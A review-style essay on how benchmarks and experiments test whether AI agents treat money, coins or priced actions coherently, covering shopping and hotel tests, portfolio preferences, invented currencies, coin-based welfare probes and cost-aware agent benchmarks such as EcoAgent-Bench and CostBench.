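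The same experiment is the closest successor to the ACES price test, though its reference model was still GPT-4o. With a 2 per cent price gap, GPT-4o bought the more expensive copy in 2 per cent of trials and the Claude Sonnet model in 8 per cent. GPT-4o mini did so in 35 per cent of trials at a 10 per cent gap and in 21 per cent at an 80 per cent gap. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bought the more expensive copy about half the time at gaps of up to 10 per cent. Its choices are almost no evidence of how it values money, because in the wider set of experiments it picked whichever option came first about 97 per cent of the time.

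Buecheler and colleagues paired products with matching ratings and specifications, and added "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to one and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" to the other. Both sentences report the same fact. When the product with the first sentence cost about 22 per cent more, GPT-4o still chose it half the time. GPT-4o probably wasn't ignoring price, because it responded to a 2 per cent gap when nothing else differed. Position can't explain the result either, because the experimenters balanced the order. This is stronger evidence of a dominated choice than a missed 1 per cent discount in a screenshot.

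In all these tests, the agent sees every price. In a real shop, it also has to decide how long to look. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that run over several sessions, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it opened, for $19.99. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash looked at more options and bought another brand for $13.45. The benchmark counts the $6.54 difference as a mistake. But the products were not identical, and GPT-5-mini had not opened the cheaper one's page. Its choice may show that it searched too little, but it doesn't show that it would knowingly pay more for the same product.

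### Price as a signal of quality

Money fails the separability condition if a low price makes the agent suspect a counterfeit, as with the £25 kettle. ACES made the listings identical, but an agent can still doubt that the products are identical.

If suspicion of low prices had caused most of the failures, larger discounts should have led to more of them. Most models failed less often with larger discounts, so suspicion was probably not the main cause. The evidence is less clear from the tests in which all prices varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 never missed a lone 10 per cent discount but failed to choose the cheapest listing 4.3 per cent of the time in these tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's failure rate rose from 1.2 to 6.5 per cent. Both models may have distrusted the lowest price. But some random draws will also have given the two cheapest listings almost the same price, and eight different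 prices are harder to compare than one discounted price and seven equal ones.

Hotel bookings provide more direct evidence. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models choices among 179 real New York hotels, with prices that varied from one choice to the next. One analysis divided the prices into ten bands and estimated how each band affected a hotel's odds of being chosen compared with the cheapest band, holding features such as stars and review scores fixed. Several models favored a slightly higher price over the lowest. The effect was clearest in GPT-5.4 Nano, whose estimated odds of choosing a room in the second-cheapest band over one in the cheapest were nearly two to one. Some of this could reflect drawbacks of cheap hotels that the analysis left out. But if the model does treat a very low price as a warning sign, a tester using money as a yardstick would wrongly count its avoidance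 of the cheapest rooms as waste.

A tester could reduce this problem by using a buyer who already holds a voucher that works on only one of two identical listings. If both sellers ask the same price, the saving carries no information about the product. Buecheler and colleagues avoid a related difficulty by keeping the other product's price visible and constant, so a model doesn't have to guess what competitors charge. They accept that a model may still read price as a sign of quality.

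### When the products differ

Most shopping decisions are between different products, and the more expensive one may be better, so choosing it isn't necessarily a dominated choice. A tester can still measure how strongly an agent responds to price.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, opened two product pages in a browser and asked 17 models to put the better product in the basket. The pairs came from the same category and had similar ratings, and their prices differed by at most half. For 13 of the models, being cheaper raised a product's chance of selection by 15 to 34 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. Among thirty people who made the same choices, the effect was 9.4 points and not statistically significant. A few models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, responded to price no more strongly than the people did.

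When the two ratings were exactly equal, price mattered much more. Being cheaper raised the chance of selection by 75.5 points for GPT-5 and 93.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers didn't run this version with people, so these results can't be compared with the human figure of 9.4. When they edited the pages to make the prices equal too, the originally cheaper products lost most of their advantage. The agents were therefore reacting to the displayed price and not to some other feature that cheap products tend to share. Shopping tests could routinely include this check on separability.

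An agent that reacts strongly to price is not necessarily more rational than one that reacts weakly. An agent that always buys the cheaper toaster may serve its buyer badly when a much better one costs only £2 more. Cherep and colleagues suggest that many agents choose mainly by rating when ratings differ and by price when they don't. Widening the price gap changed the choices only modestly, which is also consistent with a rule that favours the cheaper product and gives little weight to the size of the gap.

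Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, went further and put a price on each feature of a hotel room. They gave language models 240 choices between two rooms that differed in view, floor, cancellation terms and other features, at prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They then fitted a statistical model in which a feature adds b to a room's score and each dollar of price adds p, which is normally negative. Adding the feature and raising the price by w leaves the score unchanged when b + pw = 0, so the implied willingness to pay for the feature is w = −b/p.

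The table gives results for access to the hotel's club, which offers breakfast and evening cocktails. In an earlier survey, human guests valued this access at HK$437.

| What the prompt said about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| A student travelling as cheaply as possible | −HK$190 | HK$160 | No estimate: always took the cheapest room |
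| A business traveller whose company pays for everything | HK$9,746 | HK$12,730 | HK$92,562 |

No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so a value of HK$92,562 can't be a literal price. It means that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, had almost stopped taking price into account. The negative value for Llama is also misleading, because Llama took the cheaper room in more than 95 per cent of choices for the student, which left few cases from which to estimate the value of anything else.

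When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the business traveller had also picked the more expensive room in three earlier choices, the model's estimated response to price became positive, meaning that it favoured the more expensive room, other things equal. They suggest that the model equated price with comfort, though it may have copied the earlier choices. Either way, money no longer met the condition of desirability, and a tester who assumed that a lower price is always better would have misread the results.

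The wording of the options also mattered. Cutting the description of the club to a bare mention roughly halved its implied value for all three models. An exchange rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold when the wording changes, even if the room and the price stay the same. A hotel could exploit this by writing a longer description.

### Whose money is it?

In ACES, the buyer would bear the loss if the shop were real, so the price test measures how well the agent serves the buyer more directly than it measures the agent's own coherence. Treating a failure as incoherence requires assuming that the agent wants to save the buyer's money. That assumption is plausible for an assistant told to shop on someone's behalf, but the test doesn't establish it. An agent that cared only about filling the basket could pick the more expensive of two identical products without violating any of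 its own preferences.

The business traveller complicates this further, because the agent chooses the room, the traveller enjoys it and the company pays. The company might object to an expensive room, although according to the prompt the company wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The tester has to decide whose interests count before calling any part of the bill a waste.

A model can spend freely for an executive and carefully for a student and still be coherent, as a good human assistant would be. ACES shows how easily a prompt can shift these priorities. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritise price, a 10 per cent price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by 165 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent under the original prompt. If a tester combined choices made under both prompts, they might fit no single ranking, even if the agent followed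 each prompt consistently. A test of coherence should therefore keep the client and the instructions fixed.

A purchase record is a limited measure even of how well an agent serves its buyer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that ACES and similar studies don't establish that the product an agent selects is the one that benefits the buyer most. The tests with identical listings come closest, because almost any buyer would prefer to pay less for the same thing. When the products differ, a tester needs to know the buyer's tastes. In Kireyev's *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same sets of options. These averages show that Phi-4 Mini spends more, but not which agent serves a given traveller better.

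Selling agents have a more definite goal, since their principal normally wants profit. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a benchmark based on repeated auctions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept a ledger of prices and expected profits and told itself to stick to it. When market conditions changed in round 30, Claude Opus 4.5 lost a sale, treated the loss as an anomaly and adapted two or three rounds later than Opus 4.6. The delay may have cost its principal money. But a seller who doesn't yet know the market has changed hasn't knowingly passed up a better price, so the lost sale is evidence of slow learning rather than a dominated choice.

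An agent can also pass every test with identical products and still have circular preferences. Suppose it buys the cheaper of two kettles unless the other's rating is more than 0.3 stars higher. Kettle A costs £25 and has 4.0 stars, kettle B costs £30 and has 4.2, and kettle C costs £35 and has 4.4. The agent picks A over B and B over C because the ratings are close, but it picks C over A because C's rating is 0.4 stars higher. It would never pay more for an identical kettle, so it would score perfectly on the ACES price tests. But a seller who offered the right swaps could move it from A to C to B and back to A. To find the inconsistency, a tester would have to make the agent choose between the kettles in each of the three pairs, with the same buyer and instructions each time.

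## Money that exists only in the prompt: portfolios, invented currencies and coins

In a shopping test, the money belongs to a buyer. Other experiments have no buyer and ask a language model which of several sums or investments it would prefer, so the money is only a number in the prompt. The tester can set every amount exactly, and no client's interests complicate the choice. But the model will never receive or spend the money, so it is less clear why it should choose more of it.

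### Twelve models choose a portfolio

The portfolio experiment in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* covers twelve models available in June 2026, seven with downloadable weights and five that run only on their developers' servers. Each prompt describes two portfolios by their expected annual return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return may vary. The model must reply with the letter of the portfolio it prefers, without reasoning first.

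In some pairs, one portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower standard deviation. All twelve models scored 1.000 on these pairs. The score counts a pair as a success if the better portfolio is the more likely answer, after averaging the probabilities over both orders of presentation. Language models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they assign, so a model could choose the worse portfolio 49 per cent of the time and still score 1.000.

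The experimenters' own estimates suggest how often this might happen. They gave a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where β measures aversion to risk. Another number, κ, measures how strongly a model responds to differences in value: the logarithm of the odds of choosing one portfolio over another is κ times the difference in V.

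The best portfolio in the experiment had a return of 18 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and the worst had a return of 2 and a standard deviation of 55. For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.0091 and κ is 0.0386, so the two portfolios are worth about 14.1 and −25.6, and the log odds of choosing the best one are about 1.5. The formula implies that Llama would choose the worst portfolio over the best about 18 per cent of the time. Gemma 4, whose κ is nearly forty times as large, would practically never do so. If the portfolios were closer, with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 against 9 and 25, Llama would choose the worse one about 47 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 about 5.5 per cent. These rates are calculated from a fitted formula, not observed, but they show how differently two models with perfect scores might behave.

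A tester can learn little from such slips about how a model ranks portfolios. For the seven open models, the most likely answer was the better portfolio in all 1,260 comparisons. The slips matter if the tester wants to know what happens when an investor acts on single answers, because the investor would lose money from each one.

The models differed much more on the other measures.

| Model | Independence | Transitivity | Strength of response (κ) | Risk aversion (β) |
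|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.968 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.000 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 0.983 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.986 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 0.857 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.957 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
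| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.987 | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.994 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.039 | 0.009 |

Independence here means that the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the menu. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score for that comparison is 2/(1 + r). A score of 0.122 means the odds changed fifteenfold, and 0.920 means they changed by about 17 per cent.

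The scores don't rank the models cleanly by consistency, because a model that responds strongly to everything has more room to shift. The experimenters trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but κ values of 1, 2 and 4. Their independence scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. This may partly explain why Gemma 4 scored lowest of the twelve and the original Llama 3.1 8B highest, though Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite combined a high κ with a high score. A model that fails this test hasn't necessarily lost anything, because the odds shift between two portfolios and neither has to be better than the other in every respect.

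Transitivity is more closely related to the money pump. The experimenters tested it on sets of three portfolios, and Claude 4.5 Haiku violated it in about one case in seven. Some of these violations may be due to chance. The experimenters estimated the model's preferences from 25 answers to each prompt, so when it is nearly indifferent between two portfolios, a few answers can reverse their apparent order.

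Near-ties also revealed a bias towards one position on the menu. Among the seven open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both measures, so a test that offered only dominated alternatives would have missed the bias. Position decided 14 per cent of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42 per cent when the two portfolios were about equally good by the fitted formula. In a further test of four small models, asking for reasoning first made the bias stronger in all four and reversed the favoured position in one.

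### When caution looks like waste

A model that chose the portfolio with the lower return and the higher standard deviation might not be making a mistake, because, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* acknowledges, an investor who likes risk can rationally prefer it. Suppose the returns in the closer pair above follow a bell curve. The portfolio with an expected return of 9 per cent then has about a 2.1 per cent chance of gaining more than 60 per cent, while the one with an expected return of 10 per cent has about a 0.6 per cent chance. Someone with a debt that only such a gain could pay off should choose the portfolio with the lower expected return.

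The paper describes its result as respect for stochastic dominance. Strictly, that requires the better portfolio to have at least as good a chance of beating every possible target, which it doesn't in this example. With bell-shaped returns, however, anyone averse to risk should prefer the higher return and lower standard deviation. The experimenters tested the models on separate pairs in which the higher return came with more risk, and found that all twelve were averse to risk. So it is reasonable to treat choosing the worse portfolio as a mistake for these models, but the tester has to measure their attitude to risk first.

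Attitudes to risk cause more trouble if the tester treats expected return as the good to maximise. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and a risky one returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The risky one has the higher value V if β is below 4/739, or about 0.0054. Gemma 4 and both Qwen models fall below this threshold and would usually take the risky portfolio, while GPT-4o and Ministral would usually take the safe one. The safe choice gives up 4 percentage points of return on average, and a tester who counted those points as waste would be penalising GPT-4o for being cautious.

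The tester also can't measure a model's caution once and correct for it everywhere. When the experimenters presented the same figures in a more compact layout, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. These shifts probably come from the models rather than the method, which seems able to recover a stable attitude where one exists. When the experimenters trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios that the copies had not seen in training.

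Information about other people's choices can also change how much risk a model accepts. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, bets on a fair coin. Each bet could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. The models first read about an invented experiment in which most people avoided such bets or, in another version, accepted them. The researchers used each model's answers to estimate how heavily it weighed a loss compared with an equal gain. Qwen weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about cautious people, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about bold ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the number of participants in the invented experiment from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

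A model that turns down a fair coin flip to win $6 or lose $5 gives up 50 cents on average. But the refusal isn't a dominated choice, because it leaves the model $5 better off whenever the bet would have lost. If a tester added up the average gains the model gave up, the total would depend heavily on what the model had just read about other people.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Economists have tried to remove the effect of risk attitudes by paying participants in lottery tickets for one fixed prize. Suppose each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. If the prize has a utility of 1 and no prize has a utility of 0, a participant with n tickets has an expected utility of n/100, so the fiftieth ticket is worth as much as the first, however the participant feels about risking money.

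A cautious person might well prefer a sure €40 to an even chance of €100 or nothing, and that could be a matter of taste. If the payoffs are instead tickets that each add one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize, a sure 40 tickets give a 40 per cent chance of the prize, while an even chance of 100 tickets or none gives a 50 per cent chance. Even the cautious person should then choose the gamble, because taking the sure tickets is a dominated choice.

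The statistician Cedric Smith proposed the method of paying in lottery tickets in 1961. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, proposed it independently and put it into practice. Theories of bargaining make predictions from the players' utilities, which earlier experimenters had assumed rose in proportion to money. A player who secures 60 per cent of the tickets has a utility of 0.6, whatever the size of the prize. This makes the unit additive for each player, but utilities still can't be compared between players. A utility of 0.6 means 60 per cent of the way from nothing to *that* player's prize, and one player may want the prize far more than another.

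The method has worked poorly with people. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in tickets and another directly in money. The group paid in tickets strayed further from maximising the average payoff. The gap grew when participants could easily look up the average payoffs, so difficulty with arithmetic can't fully explain it. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout had a more favourable result in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013), where tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards indifference to risk.

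*The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019) tested the method again on 119 participants in Heidelberg. In one task, participants chose among four gambles on a coin toss, and each ticket added one percentage point to their chance of winning €5.

| Gamble | Overall chance of the prize | Tickets if heads | Tickets if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38 | 38 |
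| 2 | 40% | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 44% | 72 | 16 |
| 4 | 42% | 84 | 0 |

Only 34 per cent chose gamble 3. The other 66 per cent accepted a lower chance of the same prize, which is a dominated choice by the standard the method was supposed to provide. The loss was small, since lowering the chance of winning €5 by 6 percentage points loses 30 cents on average. In a longer task with ten choices, 17 per cent behaved as the theory predicted, and only 10 per cent did so in both tasks. Choices in the longer task were similar to those of 947 people who had done it for money in earlier studies at the same laboratory. The later journal version, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), also found that fewer than half of participants behaved as predicted.

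The theory assumes that people treat a coin toss followed by a prize draw as a single overall chance of winning. Someone who thinks of tickets as a kind of money may play safe with them. Language models might combine the two stages more reliably than people do, though many have learned from descriptions of cautious human choices. More fundamentally, the tester would be assuming part of what a coherence test is meant to check. An agent that maximises expected utility always combines the stages correctly, but the tester doesn't yet know whether the agent maximises expected utility.

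Oechssler and Sofianos mention an alternative with better results, in which participants receive the average of many draws from the gamble they choose. Averaging reduces the risk itself, so it doesn't rely on participants treating tickets correctly. It would also be easy to describe to a language model, but neither method gives the model a reason to want the prize.

### Two currencies with the same value

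A tester can mostly avoid the problem of risk attitudes by making one option worse however the gamble turns out. Yechiam and Tarabeih did this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that the two exchange one for one but that people tend to treat them differently. In one version of the prompt, for example, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and the other version reversed the names. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 units of either currency.

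Because the currencies exchange one for one, the lottery always pays 10 units and involves no financial risk. A sure 10 is worth the same, so a model can choose its favourite currency without losing money. But a sure 8 pays 2 units less than the lottery, and a sure 5 pays 5 less. Even an extremely cautious agent should refuse both if it cares only about the amount of money.

The verdict holds even if the model doesn't value the currencies quite equally, so the tester doesn't need to know its exact exchange rate. Suppose the model values one Tana at r Tenits, where r is at most 1. The lottery is then worth either 10 or 10r Tenits to it. A sure 8 Tenits is dominated as long as r is at least 0.8, and a sure 5 Tenits as long as r is at least 0.5. The strongest preference that the prompt attributed to people, for 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, only requires r to be below about 0.92. A model that copied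 this preference could have an r of 0.9, which would still give it no reason to take either sure amount.

Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 400 sessions, half with GPT-4o and half with Qwen 2.5. When the sure amount was 10, the model followed the human preference in 37.5 per cent of sessions, taking the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. Doing so cost nothing. When the sure amount was 5, the figure fell to 17 per cent, so in some sessions the model still gave up half the money for the favoured currency. The human preference had less effect as following it cost more, and the effect weakened most at 5 units.

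These percentages measure how closely the models followed human tastes, not how often they made dominated choices. A model that took the sure 5 in both currencies during a session would have made two dominated choices without adding to the 17 per cent. In some sessions, the model may also have misunderstood the lottery. If it noticed the 50 per cent chance of 10 Tenits but overlooked the 10 Tanas it would otherwise receive, it might reasonably have settled for 5 Tenits. That choice would show that it had misread the lottery, not that it was willing to pay for Tenits.

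Another version of the experiment gives some support to the idea that the models misread the prompt. In this version, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally would. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o's written answers treated the comparison as evidence that people preferred Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied human behaviour without understanding it. The prompt still said that people treat the currencies differently, which may have encouraged the inference. But it also gave the exchange rate, so the hint doesn't explain why a model would take 5 units when it could have had 10.

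Both models are old, and newer ones may read the lottery correctly, but the design would still be useful for testing them. Unlike a test with portfolios, it doesn't require an estimate of β, and unlike one with a shop, it gives the model little reason to treat the cheaper or smaller option as a different product. It still assumes that the model values imaginary money when nothing else is at stake.

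### Coins with nothing to buy

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, set imaginary money against something the model appeared to like, to test whether a model's choices match its stated preferences, as a possible way to measure its welfare. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Popular answers included consciousness, creativity and language. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters, one each for the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism of the model.

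In one set of sessions, the model could explore freely. In a second set, it received 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay to enter the rooms: 20 coins for its favourite topics, 2 for the criticism and 10 for either of the others. In a third set, entering a room earned coins instead: 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

| Model | Favourite topics, free entry | Favourite topics, paid entry | Favourite topics, rewarded entry | Coins at the end of rewarded sessions |
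|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% | 42 to 306 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% | 92 to 1,162 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% | 590 to 1,842 |

The percentages show the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. Opus 4 read those letters more than any others in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when entry was free, but read more criticism than anything else when criticism paid best. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference at first, then collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten-minute sessions, which were half as long as the other models'.

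The price of the favourite room was much less of a burden on the models than Tagliabue and Dung suggest. The room cost ten times as much as the cheapest, and they suggest that an ordinary consumer facing such a gap might almost stop buying the expensive good. They therefore take the 36 and 28 per cent in the paid sessions as signs of a strong preference. But a single payment of 20 coins gave access to all 20 letters in the room, so a model could read everything on its favourite topics and still have 180 coins. Opus 4 had at least 128 coins left at the end of every paid session with a recorded balance. The coins also had no other use, and Tagliabue and Dung concede in a footnote that they gave the models no reason to save or spend coins and never said what the coins were worth.

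This makes even obvious waste hard to interpret. In some sessions, Sonnet 4 repeatedly paid to enter its favourite room and left without reading anything. If the coins had been useful to it, this would clearly have been a dominated choice, because it could have kept them by staying where it was. But it had no use for the coins, and Tagliabue and Dung report that it failed to understand that one payment allowed it to keep reading. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when the prompt showed that it had plenty. These failures to understand the rules or the balance reveal little about what either model values.

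In the rewarded sessions, a model earned coins for entering a room whether or not it read the letters there, so it could collect them by walking in and out. All three models did this in at least some sessions. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that, in these cases, a model may have chosen the action with more coins without weighing the coins against the letters. In two sessions, Opus 4 collected coins from the room with the criticism and then moved on to other rooms, usually its favourite. To get the coins, it had to give up only the time it spent collecting them.

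They reply that the models would all have maximised coins if coins were all that mattered. Instead, Sonnet 3.7 collected them with no sign of conflict, Sonnet 4 wrote at length about the tension between curiosity and reward, and Opus 4 in one session stopped itself from entering more rooms. This is decent evidence that the letters influenced some of the models, but it doesn't show that a model that chased coins was weighing them against anything. The models also differed in how well they understood the rules and how often they got stuck in loops, which could produce different coin totals even if they all cared only about coins.

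The rewards may also have acted as instructions. A model can take an announcement that a room pays 20 coins as a hint that the experimenter wants it to go there, much as a buyer can take a low price as a hint about quality. The coins then fail the separability condition, because changing their number also changes how the model interprets its task.

A follow-up experiment could help separate these explanations by changing only what the coins are for. One group of models would be told that the coins disappear at the end and buy nothing, and another that every 20 coins buy an extra letter on a favourite topic. Models in both groups would have to read a letter to earn coins. If they pursued worthless coins as often as useful ones, the likely cause would be the count itself or the implied instruction. If they pursued coins mainly when the coins could buy something they had freely chosen before,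 the tester would have a reason to count lost coins as a loss to the model.

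## Priced actions in an artificial unit: EcoAgent-Bench

The coins in Tagliabue and Dung's virtual building paid for entry to rooms, but the models had no reason to save them. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, August 2026) ties an artificial unit to a task. An agent has to answer a question within a stated budget, and every search or other action has a price.

### Prices, budgets and a formula

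The agent sees a price list for its actions.

| Action | Price in units |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Search for tools | 8 |
| Search local documents by keyword | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search the web | 70 |
| Run deep research, a tool that makes a series of searches | 260 |
| Page a human | 520 |

Nobody pays these prices, and the searches return stored documents. Wu and colleagues based the rough order of the prices on real services but did not try to convert the units into dollars.

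The 304 tasks come from existing question collections. In 115 of them, the agent needs a fact that only deep research can find. In 72, an ordinary search shows the answer. Another 107 supply all the evidence and test whether the agent chooses a stronger model only when it needs one. Model prices in these tasks are on a separate scale of one to eight. The last ten contain a false premise, so the agent should look at the evidence and then decline to answer.

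Wu and colleagues define the utility U of an agent's actions by their total price C, the budget B, the value R of a correct answer and the weight λ on each unit spent:

- U = R − λC if the answer is correct and C ≤ B
- U = −λC if the answer is wrong and C ≤ B
- U = −∞ if C > B

The units add up by design and the agent can see every price, so additivity and visibility cause little trouble. Desirability is more doubtful. Saved units have no use after the task ends, so an agent has a reason to save only if it adopts the formula's cost penalty as its own preference. Under the last line, going over budget by one unit is as bad as going over by a thousand, so an agent that has already overspent can't make things worse by spending more.

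### Where dominance ends

Two of the tasks look similar, but only one can be answered from the local documents alone. That one asks who introduced a 14th-century notation system (John Kukuzelis). The other asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to (Marvel). Wu and colleagues ran simple scripts on both tasks. One script tries cheap actions first, and another uses deep research. Both scripts receive the correct answer as soon as they reach a step that would reveal it, so they test the sequence of actions rather than reading ability.

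| Question | Cheap route | Expensive route |
|---|---|---|
| Notation system, budget 90 | Correct, 82 units | Correct, 364 units |
| Album song, budget 480 | No answer, 82 units | Correct, 322 units |

On the notation question, the 82-unit route is worth R − 82λ and the 364-unit route, ignoring the budget, is worth R − 364λ. The difference is 282λ, so the 364-unit route is dominated whenever λ is positive, meaning the agent minds spending units at all. A tester doesn't need to know how much the agent minds or how much the answer is worth.

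On the album question, the cheap route is worth −82λ and the expensive one R − 322λ. One saves units and the other finds the answer, so neither dominates. The expensive route is better only if

R − 322λ > −82λ, or R > 240λ.

If λ is 1, deep research is worth 760 units more than giving up for a client who values the answer at 1,000 units, but 140 units less for a client who values it at 100. The formula leaves R and λ open, so it doesn't determine which client the agent is working for. Counting "no answer" as a failure on such questions reflects the benchmark designers' view that the answer is worth the extra units. That view is reasonable for a research assistant, but an agent that disagrees has not made a dominated choice.

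Even the verdict on the notation question depends on what the agent knows. Before searching, it can't tell that a local document contains the answer. Once it has read that document and recognised the answer, deep research is clearly wasteful unless the agent still doubts the answer and wants to check it. The album question also involves uncertainty, because deep research after a failed local search costs another 260 units and might fail too. If it finds the answer with probability q, it is worth buying only if qR > 260λ. If q is 0.5, the answer has to be worth more than 520λ.

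GPT-5.4's run on the album question shows how hindsight can mislead a tester. It searched locally, then searched the web, and gave up after spending 228 units. The cheap script gave up after 82, so GPT-5.4 spent 146 more units for the same result. But the web search might have worked, and spending units on a reasonable chance of success is not a dominated choice. Deep research would then have brought GPT-5.4's total to 488 units, over the budget of 480, so any mistake came before it gave up.

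An older benchmark, *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), avoids the trade-off by making every route reach the same goal. In its travel-planning tasks, an agent can use a separate tool for each step or combined tools that cover several steps. Single steps cost between 15 and 25 units, and a combined tool costs the sum of its steps plus or minus a small random amount. In one example, the best route costs 83.40 and the agent's route costs 84.33. According to the prompt, cost matters most and total cost alone decides the agent's score. Under those instructions, the agent's route is dominated, and the tester can establish this without a value for R.

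GPT-5 took the cheapest route in 95.5 per cent of five-step tasks and 74.8 per cent of eight-step tasks. When prices changed partway through, its rate fell to about 35 per cent in the hardest setting. The drop on longer tasks probably reflects a harder search more than any change in GPT-5's preferences. The benchmark leaves out tools that do everything in one call, which leaves 15 ways to divide five steps among tools and 127 ways to divide eight. Liu and colleagues found that models did better when they listed more of the possible routes and when the routes differed more in price.

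The losses were also tiny. GPT-4o found the cheapest five-step route only 13.7 per cent of the time, but it overpaid by an average of just 0.23 units on a job that costs about 100, excluding tasks with redundant calls. Redundant calls added more to the loss, raising the average to 1.18 units. As in the ACES price tests, counting dominated choices leads to a very different assessment from adding up the losses.

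### Why always spending scores well

EcoAgent-Bench's main measure, strict success, requires the agent to answer correctly, look at the evidence and keep its total within the budget. It does not use λ. The size of the total makes no difference within the budget, but exceeding the budget by one unit fails the task. The wasteful 364-unit route on the notation question therefore fails only because the budget there is 90. It would pass at a budget of 480, the loosest that Wu and colleagues tried on such questions, although it would be just as dominated.

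EcoAgent-Bench divides its tasks into a group of 222 that mostly reward spending and a group of 82 that reward saving. The table shows strict success in each group for the four scripts and for three language models that chose priced actions through a tool interface.

| Agent | Spending group | Saving group | All tasks | Average units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script: deep research first | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 335 |
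| Script: keeps retrying | 100% | 0% | 73.0% | 441 |
| Script: plans around the budget | 50% | 22% | 42.4% | 173 |
| Script: cheap actions first | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 97 |

The script that keeps retrying never saves when it should, yet it passes 73 per cent of the benchmark because 222 of the 304 tasks are in the spending group. Giving the two groups equal weight would still leave it with 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues therefore add a score they call economic consistency, which is an agent's result in its worse group, so an agent has to spend on some tasks and save on others to do well. The retrying script gets 0, the deep-research script 12.2 per cent and the best of the three language models 7.3 per cent.

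This is a sensible correction, but it misses some of the waste. The spending group includes 53 tasks where the cheaper model was good enough, and both scripts that always spend pass all of them. Wu and colleagues gave all the model-choice tasks in a family the same budget so that its size wouldn't reveal which model was needed. The budget therefore covers the expensive model even when the cheap one would do, and strict success doesn't distinguish between the two choices.

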